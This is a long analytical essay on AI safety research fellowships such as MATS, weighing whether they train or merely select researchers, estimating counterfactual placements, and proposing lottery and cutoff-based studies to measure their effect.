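A fellowship gives employers no favorable evidence about the applicants it rejects. If its selection process had a validity of 0.5, MATS would reject about three quarters of its best applicants, and nobody would learn from the program what they could have done. Defenders can reply that these applicants are no worse off than if fellowships did not exist, and that they can apply again.

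That reply holds only if employers still consider people who have not done a fellowship. If hiring managers can fill their few openings with people whom trusted colleagues recommend, they have little reason to read other applications carefully. Someone rejected from a fellowship largely through bad luck would then miss out on much more than a three-month program.

Mentors may also choose people like themselves. Many mentors work for the organizations that hire fellows, so the same small group can influence who gets in, who gets a strong reference and who gets a job. If they share a blind spot, later stages of the process are unlikely to correct it.

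Teichman's interviews suggest that mentors might overlook "Connectors", researchers who create new lines of research. Technical organizations currently strongly prefer "Iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But most of the technical organizations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI does more of the routine work. A mentor who needs to finish a project this summer will understandably choose an Iterator and then recommend her for finishing it.

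Fellows respond to the same incentives. A fellow who needs a paper and a reference within three months may avoid a difficult question that could leave her with nothing to show. One MATS mentor has tried to counter this by choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking.

Employers might answer that they know what their own teams need, and that different streams look for different strengths. This is a good defense of fellowships as a service to employers, but it is less reassuring to a donor who wants the field to pursue ideas its current leaders haven't had.

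### The dispute over prestige

A fellowship with a good record of placing people in well-paid jobs will attract some applicants who mainly want the jobs. This problem became part of a wider argument after Ryan Kidd published *AI safety undervalues founders*, in which he called for the field to give more status to people who start and expand organizations. Kidd, who is one of them, acknowledged his conflict of interest.

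In *AI safety undervalues founders* he argued that the field could grow without lowering the average quality of its researchers, because most smart people do not yet work on AI safety. Even if the average did fall, he expected the growth to do more good than harm.

Critics replied that strict selection, besides removing unsuitable people, leads applicants who want the prestige to learn what impresses the selectors, which will make the signals the field relies on less trustworthy. One critic claimed that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end of the program half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival.

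Kidd rejected both claims. He said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had improved, and that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025.

The acceptance rate doesn't support Kidd's case, because a more prestigious program would attract more applicants of every kind, including those the critics worry about. The coding scores had no clear relationship with mentors' ratings of fellows, and those ratings show no clear upward trend. This evidence shows neither the steady improvement he described nor a decline.

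Someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts gave a more mixed account, saying that the later cohort had fewer outstanding people but also fewer very weak ones. Some members of the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that both sides may have been right about different fellows.

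Kidd and his critics also disagreed about what makes a good fellow. Kidd accepted that many mentors now value skill at running experiments more than knowledge of AI safety strategy, and he saw this as an advantage. His critics wanted people who understood the danger well enough to judge which projects were worth doing.

Motivation may not matter much for a single project, since someone can build an excellent research tool just because she enjoys the work. It matters more after the fellowship ends, when nobody can tell her what to work on. If she came mainly for a job at an AI company, she may be just as willing to help make its models more capable as to work on safety.

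Taking part in a fellowship has probably become weaker evidence of commitment to safety as the rewards have grown. Someone who leaves a good job for a small stipend and uncertain prospects makes a sacrifice. An Anthropic fellow receives a large stipend and has a fair chance of a job at the company, so even someone with no interest in safety might apply. Alumni who turn down better-paid work on AI capabilities to stay in safety give much clearer evidence of commitment, but a program can observe that only years after selecting them.

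## Counterfactual value under each view

When an alumnus takes a job in AI safety, the fellowship has benefited the field only if the employer would not have hired them without it and the runner-up would have done the job less well. Otherwise, the program either did not cause the placement or changed who got the job without leaving the field better off.

### What 80 placements are worth

Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them find jobs in AI safety. If 48 of those 80, or 60 percent, would have found such jobs anyway, the program caused 32 placements. The 60 percent is invented to match the earlier example, in which 48 of every 100 fellows would have found safety jobs anyway.

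Suppose employers would otherwise have given those 32 jobs to people who are 90 percent as productive. Each placement then adds a tenth of a full-time researcher, for a total gain of 3.2 full-time researchers. If the jobs would have stayed empty, the gain is 32. The placement rate is 80 percent in both cases.

The gain is the number of placements, times the share of alumni who would not have got there anyway, times the gap between an alumnus's productivity and her replacement's. Other assumptions give these results for the same 80 placements:

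| Share who would have got there anyway | Replacement 90% as productive | Replacement 50% as productive | Job would have stayed empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.6 | 28 | 56 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 16 | 32 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 4 | 8 |

Programs have published almost nothing about how replaceable their alumni are, though this matters at least as much as whether the alumni needed the program. Programs can survey alumni fairly easily, but only employers know who they would have hired instead.

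The formula is still too simple, because it ignores what the runner-up does next. If she finds other safety work that is half as valuable, each of the 32 placements adds 0.6 of a researcher instead of 0.1, and the total gain rises from 3.2 to 19.2. She may instead leave the field. A reader commenting on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* describes employers receiving 300 to 500 applications for each position, so that many similarly capable people miss out and some eventually get discouraged and look for work elsewhere.

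The alumni might also have done useful work without the program. If each of the 32 would have done independent safety research worth 0.3 of a full-time job, filling 32 otherwise empty jobs adds only 22.4 full-time equivalents.

On the screening view, a fellowship's value depends on how much worse employers' hiring choices would be without its information. On the human-capital view, the fellowship also helps the 48 alumni who would have found jobs anyway do those jobs better, a benefit the two questions don't cover. If training raises the output of each by a tenth of a full-time researcher, the field gains another 4.8 full-time equivalents, more than the 3.2 from the extra placements.

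### What alumni said in 2024

The most detailed public evidence on what MATS alumni would have done without the program comes from a survey MATS ran in early to mid-2024, more than two years ago. The survey covered alumni of the first four programs, the last of which ran in summer 2023. MATS received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent, which implies about 157 alumni in total.

Of those who replied, 49 percent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Together they made up about 36 percent of all alumni, but the true share could have been as high as 90 percent if everyone who did not reply was also doing such work. The independent researchers had no employer, so for them the replaceability question is whether a grantmaker would otherwise have funded someone equally good.

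In the survey's best-known result, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This must be a share of those who had published, since only 68 percent of respondents had. The most common kind of publication was a post on the web forum LessWrong.

The figure also combines two very different answers, "possibly" and "probably". Suppose "possibly" means a 30 percent chance that the publication would not have happened without MATS, and "probably" means 75 percent. MATS would then have been necessary for 23 percent of the publications if everyone meant "possibly", and for 59 percent if everyone meant "probably".

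Even the higher number would be weak evidence about careers. Almost nothing a person writes during a fellowship would have existed in the same form without it, but she might have written something just as good elsewhere. Smaller groups reported more specific effects. Ten percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14 percent said by one to six months, and 8 percent said it had made the publication much better.

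Some alumni saw drawbacks to having attended MATS. One believed that staying in a machine-learning job would have made them a better engineer. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70 percent sure that the change was for the better. A third said the experience had made them feel out of place in the field and slowed their involvement. The calculation should include these losses too. In the earlier example, if three of the 20 fellows without safety jobs would have found one without attending, the program's net contribution falls from 32 placements to 29.

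### The fellows who would have come unpaid

In the same survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. This worries skeptics, because people motivated enough to work unpaid for a summer are likely to find their way into AI safety whether or not a program accepts them.

It is reasonable to infer that these people were motivated, but they may still have lacked something the fellowship provided. A fellow who would have given up the stipend must have thought that the mentor, the other fellows or the credential was worth more than a summer's pay, perhaps because she could not get them anywhere else. In the survey, 72 percent of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said the same of their peers.

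Respondents also answered after the program, when they knew how it had turned out for them. For an alumna who now has a good job, saying she would have done without the money is easier than turning it down would have been at the time.

The 30 percent figure is much better evidence about the stipend than about the program. For nearly a third of respondents, the payment seems not to have affected whether they came. MATS had already cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after summer 2023 because of feedback from alumni. A lower stipend could still exclude some people, since the other 70 percent may include those with children, debts or no savings who needed the money to attend. They may also be the least likely to enter the field on their own.

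### The update that MATS promised

In a comment under the 2024 report, MATS said that its survey was incomplete, so it was researching where every alumnus had gone to work and would publish the results separately. Kidd has since said that MATS is working on an updated impact analysis, but MATS does not seem to have published another analysis of what alumni would have done without the program.

The closest thing to an update is the 2025 alumni survey. MATS reports where 106 of the respondents work, by cohort. Combining the cohorts gives about 95 percent at AI safety organizations and about 81 percent at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These two figures are compatible only if most respondents counted a frontier lab as an AI safety organization. MATS's written summary gives a different range for safety organizations, 50 to 80 percent or more. The figures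 are too unclear to serve as a placement rate, and MATS recommends treating the survey as an upper bound in its overview of the analysis.

### Clay's count of 647 fellows

Clay's *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?*, written from outside the programs, is the largest attempt to follow fellows from several of them. It covers 647 people from nine programs, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and IAPS. It probably dates from around the end of 2025, since a reader compares its 218 MATS profiles with a total of 446 alumni, the figure that The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* gave in January 2026.

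Clay found that about 80 percent of the alumni were still working in AI safety. He calls the figure "directional" because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counts as AI safety. It covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, whom he estimates at a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If only half of the alumni he could not find were still in AI safety, the share among all alumni would be 60 to 65 percent. Some senior people may also have removed the fellowship from their profiles, which would bias his figure downward.

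His data also show that several programs can take credit for one career. About 21 percent of the people he found had done at least one other fellowship, and at ERA, 20 percent went on to another. If someone goes from ERA to MATS and then to a job at an AI company, both programs can truthfully count her as a placement, so adding up their figures overstates the number of people placed.

Someone who has already completed one fellowship is also fairly likely to enter the field without a second. Of the MATS fellows Clay found, 15 percent had done another fellowship first. The real share may be higher, because people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles.

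Clay called the share of fellows who would have entered AI safety anyway the "Golden Egg" and asked for collaborators to help him estimate it. Retention rates cannot replace that estimate, and they can even rank programs in the wrong order. Suppose one program places 80 of its 100 fellows in safety jobs, and 60 percent of those 80 would have got there anyway. A second program places 40 of its 100 fellows, and 10 percent of those 40 would have got there anyway. The first program caused 32 placements and the second caused 36, although the second has half the placement rate.

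In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek expects fellows who care less about the field's mission to leave more often, but thinks a program has more potential to change what they do. She also doubts that retention across all later-stage fellowships is much above 80 percent, and gives reasons it may be lower, especially for short or remote programs.

### Getting there sooner

Ryan Kidd says that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them whatever they need to succeed. He does not claim that all MATS alumni would have failed to find jobs without it. On this account, someone who would have entered the field anyway can still count as a success if MATS helped her enter it earlier.

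If each of the 48 alumni who would have found jobs anyway starts nine months sooner, the program adds 36 years of work. This is substantial, but less than the 160 years from 32 extra placements that last five years each. Both gains depend on replaceability. When the number of jobs is fixed, an alum who starts sooner delays someone else's start. If that person would have been 90 percent as productive during those nine months, the 36 years shrink to 3.6.

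The value of a head start depends on how long the work will remain useful. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, within a few years. If only the next three years count, a researcher who starts in month 3 instead of month 12 contributes 33 months of work instead of 24, an increase of 38 percent. Over a thirty-year career, the same head start adds less than 3 percent.

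Kidd also argues that fellows must lack better options, because MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a good safety organization. Presumably, anyone offered such a job would take it. This is persuasive about a fellow's options when she accepts her place, but she might have found a job three months later. If she stays for the full extension, she could start work at her employer later than she would have without MATS, although she does research in the meantime.

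Kidd thinks that without programs like MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organizations would still struggle to grow. MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants at the time, and he said many of those it rejected were very good researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who could not find better options.

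If he is right, few fellows would have found good mentors on their own, which supports the claim that they needed MATS. But there would also be plenty of capable people ready to take any job that an alumnus did not, which makes alumni easier to replace and weakens the case for MATS.

### What survives if fellows learn nothing

A fellowship can give a fellow a head start without teaching her anything. If an employer trusts her a year sooner because a mentor vouches for her, she starts work a year sooner. Several other benefits don't depend on learning either.

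People who would have found jobs anyway may find more suitable ones. If a mentor discovers that one fellow is much better at building experiments than at theory, and that another is much better at theory, each can take the job that suits them. Suppose this makes each of the 48 alumni who would have been in the field anyway more productive by a tenth of a full-time researcher. The gain is 4.8 full-time equivalents, the same as in the training example. But it disappears if an alumnus's better job leaves someone else with a worse one.

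A fellowship can also save employers time, even if it changes none of their hires. Suppose each of the 80 placements saves an employer 50 hours of reading applications and interviewing. That adds up to 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, much of it by senior staff. Mentors who meet 100 fellows for an hour a week over twelve weeks spend 1,200 hours, which leaves 2,800. Applicants' time could easily cancel the rest, since 2,000 people spending only two hours each would use 4,000 hours. The net saving is therefore smaller than the initial 4,000 hours, though an hour of a senior researcher's time may be worth many hours of an applicant's.

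New organizations may be the largest benefit. Zurek reports that 10 percent of MATS alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations. In the 2024 survey, one respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Kidd attributes the statement to Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

The founders of Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside AI models during training, were more cautious. They found MATS's influence very hard to judge. They thought something like their research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. The founders of Cadenza Labs said that without MATS, probably no version of their organization would have existed. A version of PRISM Eval would "possibly" have existed, according to its response, but MATS gave it a head start of more than six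 months and made it much higher quality.

These statements deserve more weight than the average survey answer because founders know in detail how their organizations began. They are less likely to know whether someone else would have started a similar one. A new organization also takes staff and grants that might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Founders could benefit from a fellowship without learning any research skills, since they may meet their co-founders there or gain the standing to raise money. Zurek notes that incubators and funders usually want founders to have credibility first, and that founders usually get it through the research route. She has found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. She guesses that people start at most a few dozen organizations a year, and that perhaps only a few have much impact.

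| Benefit | If fellows learn nothing | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A job for someone who would not have got there | Survives | The runner-up would have been clearly worse, or the job would have stayed empty |
| An earlier start | Survives | The same, for the months she gains |
| A more suitable job | Survives if mentors discover something new about fellows | Nobody else ends up in a worse job |
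| Saved search costs | Survives | Employers trust the program's judgment |
| New organizations | Partly survives, through contacts and credibility | Nobody else would have founded something similar |
| Better work by people who would have found jobs anyway | Disappears | The skills last |

### Do the ablest fellows need a fellowship?

People who run and evaluate these programs disagree about which fellows account for most of the benefit. The organizer of a short AI safety course with about 15 places says it exists mostly for its three best participants, because they often have more impact than the other twelve combined. The organizer has never seen someone rated in the bottom tenth of those admitted turn out to be in the top tenth.

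The opposing argument is that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. They may do the most valuable work, but little of it is due to the program. On this view, a fellowship makes the most difference to people who barely get in.

Whether the best fellows account for most of the benefit depends on how unequal fellows' impact is. Suppose the top three fellows each produce 10 units of valuable work and the other twelve each produce 1. If the program is responsible for 40 percent of what the twelve produce, it adds 4.8 units. It would add the same amount through the top three if it were responsible for only 16 percent of their 30 units.

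A fellowship could add value by helping people start work in the field sooner. Starting six months earlier adds about 17 percent to a researcher's output if only the next three years count, but less than 2 percent over a thirty-year career. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have good reason to concentrate on the most able fellows, even if those fellows would all have entered the field eventually.

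The claim that the best people need the least help also assumes that others recognize them early. The senior researcher who looked back at 60 newcomers did not at first pick out the two who later seemed best, and employers might have passed over them too. The founders of Apollo and Cadenza Labs, who would count as outstanding by most standards, say their organizations needed MATS.

MATS found a link between alumni's earlier and later publications, which suggests that many productive alumni were already visibly productive when they arrived. Employers would have noticed these people most easily without the program.

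A moderate version of the long-tail argument seems right. A program that helps its strongest fellows a little may do more good than one that helps its weakest fellows a lot. But nobody has measured how much MATS or any similar program helps its strongest fellows. The founders' statements come from people who succeeded, and alumni surveys leave out equally able applicants who succeeded without a fellowship.

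### Junior researchers or senior supervisors?

Whether someone equally good would have filled an alumnus's job depends on what the field is short of. Zurek concludes that AI safety already has strong programs for bringing in young researchers but lacks senior people to supervise them. Research managers seem particularly hard to find. She still expects new programs to do a lot of good if they aim at more senior people or at jobs that organizations cannot currently fill.

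Suppose the field has ten supervisors who can each take on four junior researchers, so there are 40 junior jobs. If a fellowship produces 40 more capable juniors, that doesn't add any jobs. An alumnus who takes a job from a runner-up who is 90 percent as good adds a tenth of a researcher. A new supervisor makes room for four more juniors, so if capable candidates are waiting and someone can pay them, she adds about 40 times as much as the alumnus, before counting her own research.

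However, a shortage of supervisors can also leave junior jobs empty. The hiring interviews suggested that an organization may prefer to leave a job empty rather than hire someone who needs a lot of help. An alumna who can work alone might then fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, so she counts fully toward the 32 in the original example. If she still needs close supervision, she uses time that a supervisor could have given to someone else, and her contribution is closer to the tenth of a researcher used to get the 3.2. Training therefore matters a great deal if it makes people independent, and so does screening if it finds people who already are.

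Research is also only part of the field. According to Zurek, nearly half of the AI company positions on one well-known job board for high-impact careers asked for information security skills, but few programs teach them. Generalist jobs, such as running operations, often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements. An experienced head of operations may let an organization hire several more researchers. A fellow who takes such a job could contribute more than she would as another junior researcher, and Zurek points out that good research managers do not have to be great researchers. But research fellowships choose people mainly for research ability, so these moves depend partly on luck.

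Zurek's conclusions are plausible but need some caution. She had worked around AI safety for only four months when she published the review. She relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, so Kidd's statement that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows does not independently confirm her conclusions. Research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, also points to a shortage of senior people. Zurek is least confident in the part of her review on policy work because she found so little recent information about it.

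AI may change which researchers are in short supply. Zurek writes that recent progress in AI is already shifting demand toward experienced people and that the need for junior researchers will probably keep falling. If AI systems can run routine experiments, an employer that doesn't hire an alumnus may give the work to a model instead. A fellow who has learned only to carry out someone else's experiments would then be easy to replace, even if she does it well.

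Automation could instead make room for more junior researchers. If AI tools answer most of a junior researcher's questions, a supervisor who could manage four people might manage eight. This would help only if the juniors can do something the tools cannot, such as noticing that an experiment does not test what it was meant to test.

Today's junior researchers are also the main source of future supervisors. If organizations stop hiring beginners because AI does their work more cheaply, fellowships may become one of the few places where a beginner can learn research judgment from an expert. That would make training more valuable, but if it takes five years to turn a fellow into a supervisor, someone who starts in 2026 won't be ready until 2031. A donor who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made before then would do better to help experienced researchers from other fields move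 into AI safety now.

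## Studies that could tell training from selection

A program could learn how much of its alumni's success comes from selection by comparing their later careers with those of the applicants it rejected. Most programs already have these applicants' scores and contact details. But none of the best-known programs seems to have published such a comparison, and comparing careers alone would not show whether fellows had become better researchers.

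### What programs publish about their results

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programs audited 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR, ERA, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The auditor used AI to find the programs' claims, then checked each figure against the live page.

| What the programs publish | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
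| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

Some of the headline figures are impossible to interpret. BlueDot claims that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define these roles or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd argues that it had more reason to commission one because it struggled to raise money.

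The audit could cover only public documents. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, the main funder, has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never released them. It may therefore know more than anyone else, but outsiders can't check whether its investigations included a comparison group.

ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps and was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, a cost per outcome and an estimate for alumni who did not reply. ML4Good chose its measures before surveying the alumni. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

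Without a comparison group, even careful tracking of participants leaves open whether a program trained them or selected them. The organizers of a 2022 introductory course on AI alignment looked up all 342 people they had admitted. They judged that 18 were working on AI safety at the start and 123 about two years later. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and the organizers believed that most of those 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to enter it. Looking up the roughly 108 applicants the organizers rejected in the same way would have given some idea of how many of the 85 needed the course.

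Asking participants what helped them can't replace these studies. In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them in hiring rounds. Forty-nine percent said it had improved their skills, and 38 percent said it had given them credentials or experience that employers could easily recognize. These answers may be sincere but wrong. The operators of an advice service for farmers ran a survey and a randomized trial together in 2024, according to a guest article on NextBillion, a site about business and development. More farmers recommended the service than criticized it, but the trial found that it had not taught them more about good farming practice.

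### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity study, the method that Clark and Martorell used on high school diplomas. Suppose again that a program admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. The researchers first choose an outcome and a date, such as working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Then they look up every applicant near the cutoff. They might find the following (the numbers are invented).

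| Application score | Decision | Working on AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | Rejected | 34% |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 39% |
| 70–74 | Admitted | 59% |
| 75–79 | Admitted | 64% |

Suppose also that 65 percent of all fellows and 15 percent of all rejected applicants work in the field. Most of that 50-point gap is a selection effect, because the rejected group includes many people who had little chance of a research career. The gap between the fellows and rejected applicants nearest the cutoff is only 20 points.

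Even the 20-percentage-point gap partly reflects selection, since people who scored 72 were probably a little better than people who scored 67. On both sides of the cutoff, the success rate is five percentage points higher for every five additional points of score. Extending both trends to the cutoff gives success rates of 41.5 percent for people who barely missed and 56.5 percent for people who barely got in. The estimated effect of admission is the difference, 15 percentage points.

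Some people decline their offers. If 80% of applicants just above the cutoff attend, and nobody just below it does, researchers would usually divide the 15-point difference by 0.8 and report an effect of about 19 points on those who attend. This correction assumes that an offer doesn't help someone who declines it. That assumption is wrong if employers value admission itself, so researchers should also report the effect of the offer.

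The method works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff. Researchers can check whether applicants just above it already had more publications than those just below, which would suggest that the groups differed from the start. They can also check whether suspiciously many applicants scored exactly 70, a sign that reviewers raised the scores of applicants they favored. ML4Good takes everyone who meets a fixed standard rather than filling a set number of places. Researchers can still use the method there, provided that staff set the standard before they see who is close to it.

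### Where the cutoff is at MATS

In practice, MATS's composite score for applicants who wanted to run experiments did not determine who got in. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the 575 such applicants who reached the final stage into tenths by score. Mentors ranked 38 percent of the top tenth and 19 percent of the bottom tenth, but the share did not rise steadily with score. They ranked 30 percent of the third-lowest tenth and less than 2 percent of the tenth just above it.

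The percentages imply that about 32 of the roughly 130 people whom mentors ranked came from the lowest three tenths. This conflicts with MATS's conclusion that rejecting everyone below the 30th or 40th percentile would not have denied anyone a real chance. More important for a regression discontinuity study, no score in this group separates people who got in from people who did not.

The stage before had a clearer cutoff, because the composite largely decided whose applications the mentors saw. But MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the ordinary way. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff therefore had the same outcome, so comparing them would reveal nothing about the fellowship.

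The most useful cutoffs are in the mentors' lists, which include the 63 people on the waiting list. Researchers could line up each stream's list at the point where its offers stopped and compare the last few people above it with the first few below. Some waitlisted applicants will get in when others decline, and some will succeed in a later round, so the study should group people by the first decision, not by whether they ever became fellows.

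### Choosing by lottery

A lottery would give a more reliable answer. Suppose a program has 126 places. It admits its 96 strongest applicants as usual, then draws 30 names at random from the next 60. The winners and losers differ only by chance, so researchers can compare their careers without fitting trend lines. The result also applies to all 60 applicants in the lottery, whereas a regression discontinuity study estimates the effect for people right at the cutoff.

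The comparison has to include every winner, even those who decline the place or drop out. If researchers counted only the winners who finished, they would be comparing all the losers with an unusually committed group.

Neither method can show whether the program helped the field as a whole. Suppose that 15 of the 30 winners and 15 of the 30 losers would have found safety jobs without the program. The program then helps five more winners get jobs that would otherwise have gone to five of the losers. Now 20 winners and 10 losers have safety jobs, a gap of 33 percentage points, but the number of people working on AI safety has not changed. The auditor suggests asking hiring managers about the runner-up when they hire, while they still remember the shortlist.

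### Separating skill from the credential and the contacts

Both methods remove the selection effect, but if the outcome is a job, they measure all of the fellowship's benefits together. Several other comparisons can isolate some of those benefits.

| Comparison | Outcome | What the gap mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners and losers | Jobs | Training, credential, contacts and money together |
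| Lottery winners and losers | Blind-scored research task | Research skill |
| Near misses with and without a certificate | Jobs and interviews | The credential |
| Fellows with more and less mentoring | Blind-scored research task | The teaching |

The most direct test of the human-capital view would be to have fellows and narrowly rejected applicants each spend a day on the same unfamiliar research problem. Experienced researchers would grade the answers without knowing who had been a fellow. The first test should come soon after the program ends, before fellows have learned much in their next jobs.

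Applicants have already done such tasks for the chance of a place, as 87 people did when they completed the five-hour engineering test for the Anthropic and OpenAI stream. Repeating that test would show how much each person had improved since applying, though it would measure skill in engineering more than in choosing research questions. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would need to be paid, because they would have nothing else to gain. Someone would also have to supervise the test, because MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI on its research-taste exercise.

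To measure the effect of the credential alone, a program could take applicants it narrowly rejected but who met its standard, and give a random half of them a letter saying so that they could show to employers. Neither half would receive training. If the people with letters got more interviews, the letters must have caused the difference, either by impressing employers or by encouraging recipients to apply for more jobs. Counting applications too would help separate these two effects. A related proposal is to give applicants who lose an admissions lottery a certificate saying that they were good enough and lost only the draw.

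This second version would make an ordinary lottery much more informative. Suppose 60 percent of winners find safety jobs, compared with 52 percent of losers with a certificate and 40 percent of losers without one. The certificate would then account for 12 of the 20 percentage points between winners and losers without a certificate. The other 8 would come from the mentoring, contacts, money and personal reference that only the winners had.

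A program could also keep its admissions process unchanged and randomly give half its fellows an extra weekly hour with a mentor or research manager. All fellows would list the same program on their CVs, so the credential could not explain a difference in their later work. But an extra hour with a mentor may also lead to a warmer reference, so the study should measure performance on a blind-scored task rather than whether fellows get jobs.

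### How many people a study needs

The main practical difficulty is that cohorts are small. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is about

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

where *p* is the success rate without the program and *q* is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. It gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, called 80 percent power, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If half of near misses find safety jobs and admission raises that to 75 percent, each group needs 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.1875) / 0.0625, or about 55 people.

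| Share finding safety jobs | People per group, lottery | People on each side of the cutoff, regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 75% | 55 | 220 |
| Rises from 50% to 65% | 167 | 670 |
| Rises from 50% to 60% | 385 | 1,540 |
| Rises from 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 6,250 |

The last column is four times the lottery figure, on the assumption that scores are spread evenly around the cutoff and that success rises linearly with score. This design needs more people because admission and score are so closely correlated that separating their effects takes a lot of data.

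MATS could run a rough version on its own. If it compared the 63 people on one cohort's waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers, it could reliably detect a rise from 50 to about 74 percent. With three cohorts, it could detect a rise to 64 percent. This comparison would not correct for scores, so selection would still slightly affect the result.

Most other programs are much too small. LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent with a simple comparison, the 17 audited programs would each have to contribute about 23 fellows and 23 near misses. The auditor therefore recommends pooling their data. Programs would have to agree on what counts as a safety job, and the result would be an average that might not hold for any single program. Kairos, another of the audited organizations, is building a database of program participants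 and job applicants who have agreed to share their information, which could make pooling easier.

A study that uses a blind-scored task needs fewer people than one that measures a yes-or-no outcome, because grades carry more information. Detecting a gain of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per group. If everyone has already taken a similar test that correlates at 0.7 with the new one, that falls to about 32 per group, and one MATS cohort would be enough.

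A study that is too small can do harm if people misread it. Suppose 60 percent of 60 lottery winners succeed, compared with 50 percent of 60 losers. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +28 percentage points. A careless reader would conclude that the program does not work, but the data fit a large benefit equally well.

### Four studies from outside AI safety

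Economists and sociologists have used these methods on programs that resemble fellowships. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above and just below the funding line for a Dutch grant to recent PhD graduates. Over the next eight years, the winners accumulated more than twice as much further research funding as the applicants who had narrowly missed out, a difference of about €180,000.

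Part of the reason was that unsuccessful applicants stopped applying for other grants. This suggests that early success can lead to further successes without any large difference in ability, which fits the credential and money channels better than training. It also makes any near-miss study harder to interpret. If rejection discourages people, some of the gap between fellows and near misses reflects harm to those who were rejected, and that part is not a gain to the field.

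In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2000 to study how awards affected research output. Winning an award led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20 percent. This is closer to what the human-capital view predicts. But an award also pays for research time and may keep someone in science who would otherwise have left, so the extra publication does not prove that the recipient became a better scientist.

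The effect is also modest. An AI safety fellowship that raised later publications by 20 percent would be doing well by this standard, but nobody could detect that increase from its alumni's publication lists alone.

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) came closest to separating the channels. Start-Up Chile, a government program for young companies, gave its participants about $40,000 and office space. It then held a pitch competition to choose roughly a fifth of them for schooling and mentoring. This created two cutoffs to study, one for entering the program and one for receiving the schooling. The study found no evidence that money and office space helped by themselves, but companies that also received the schooling did significantly better, for example in raising capital.

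That result suggests that teaching, rather than money, made the difference. The credential and contacts are harder to rule out, because winning a pitch competition may itself impress investors, and the chosen companies probably met more useful people. A fellowship could copy the design by admitting a larger group to a basic program and then giving some fellows much more mentoring.

The fourth study was a randomized trial. The American Economic Association runs a two-day workshop in which senior economists advise women who are assistant professors, and for years its organizers drew participants at random from the applicants. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) found that the women given places were more likely to stay in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's top 50 institutions for economics. An interim report in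 2010 had found that, after five years, the first group of participants averaged three more publications than the control group and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a leading journal.

Advice and contacts are the most likely explanations for the workshop's effect. Two days was too short to teach much technical economics to people who already had doctorates, and attendance would hardly sway a tenure committee. A fellowship could similarly help a capable researcher who needs someone to tell her which project to drop and whom to show her draft to. If such researchers are typical, much of a fellowship's benefit might come from a few conversations.

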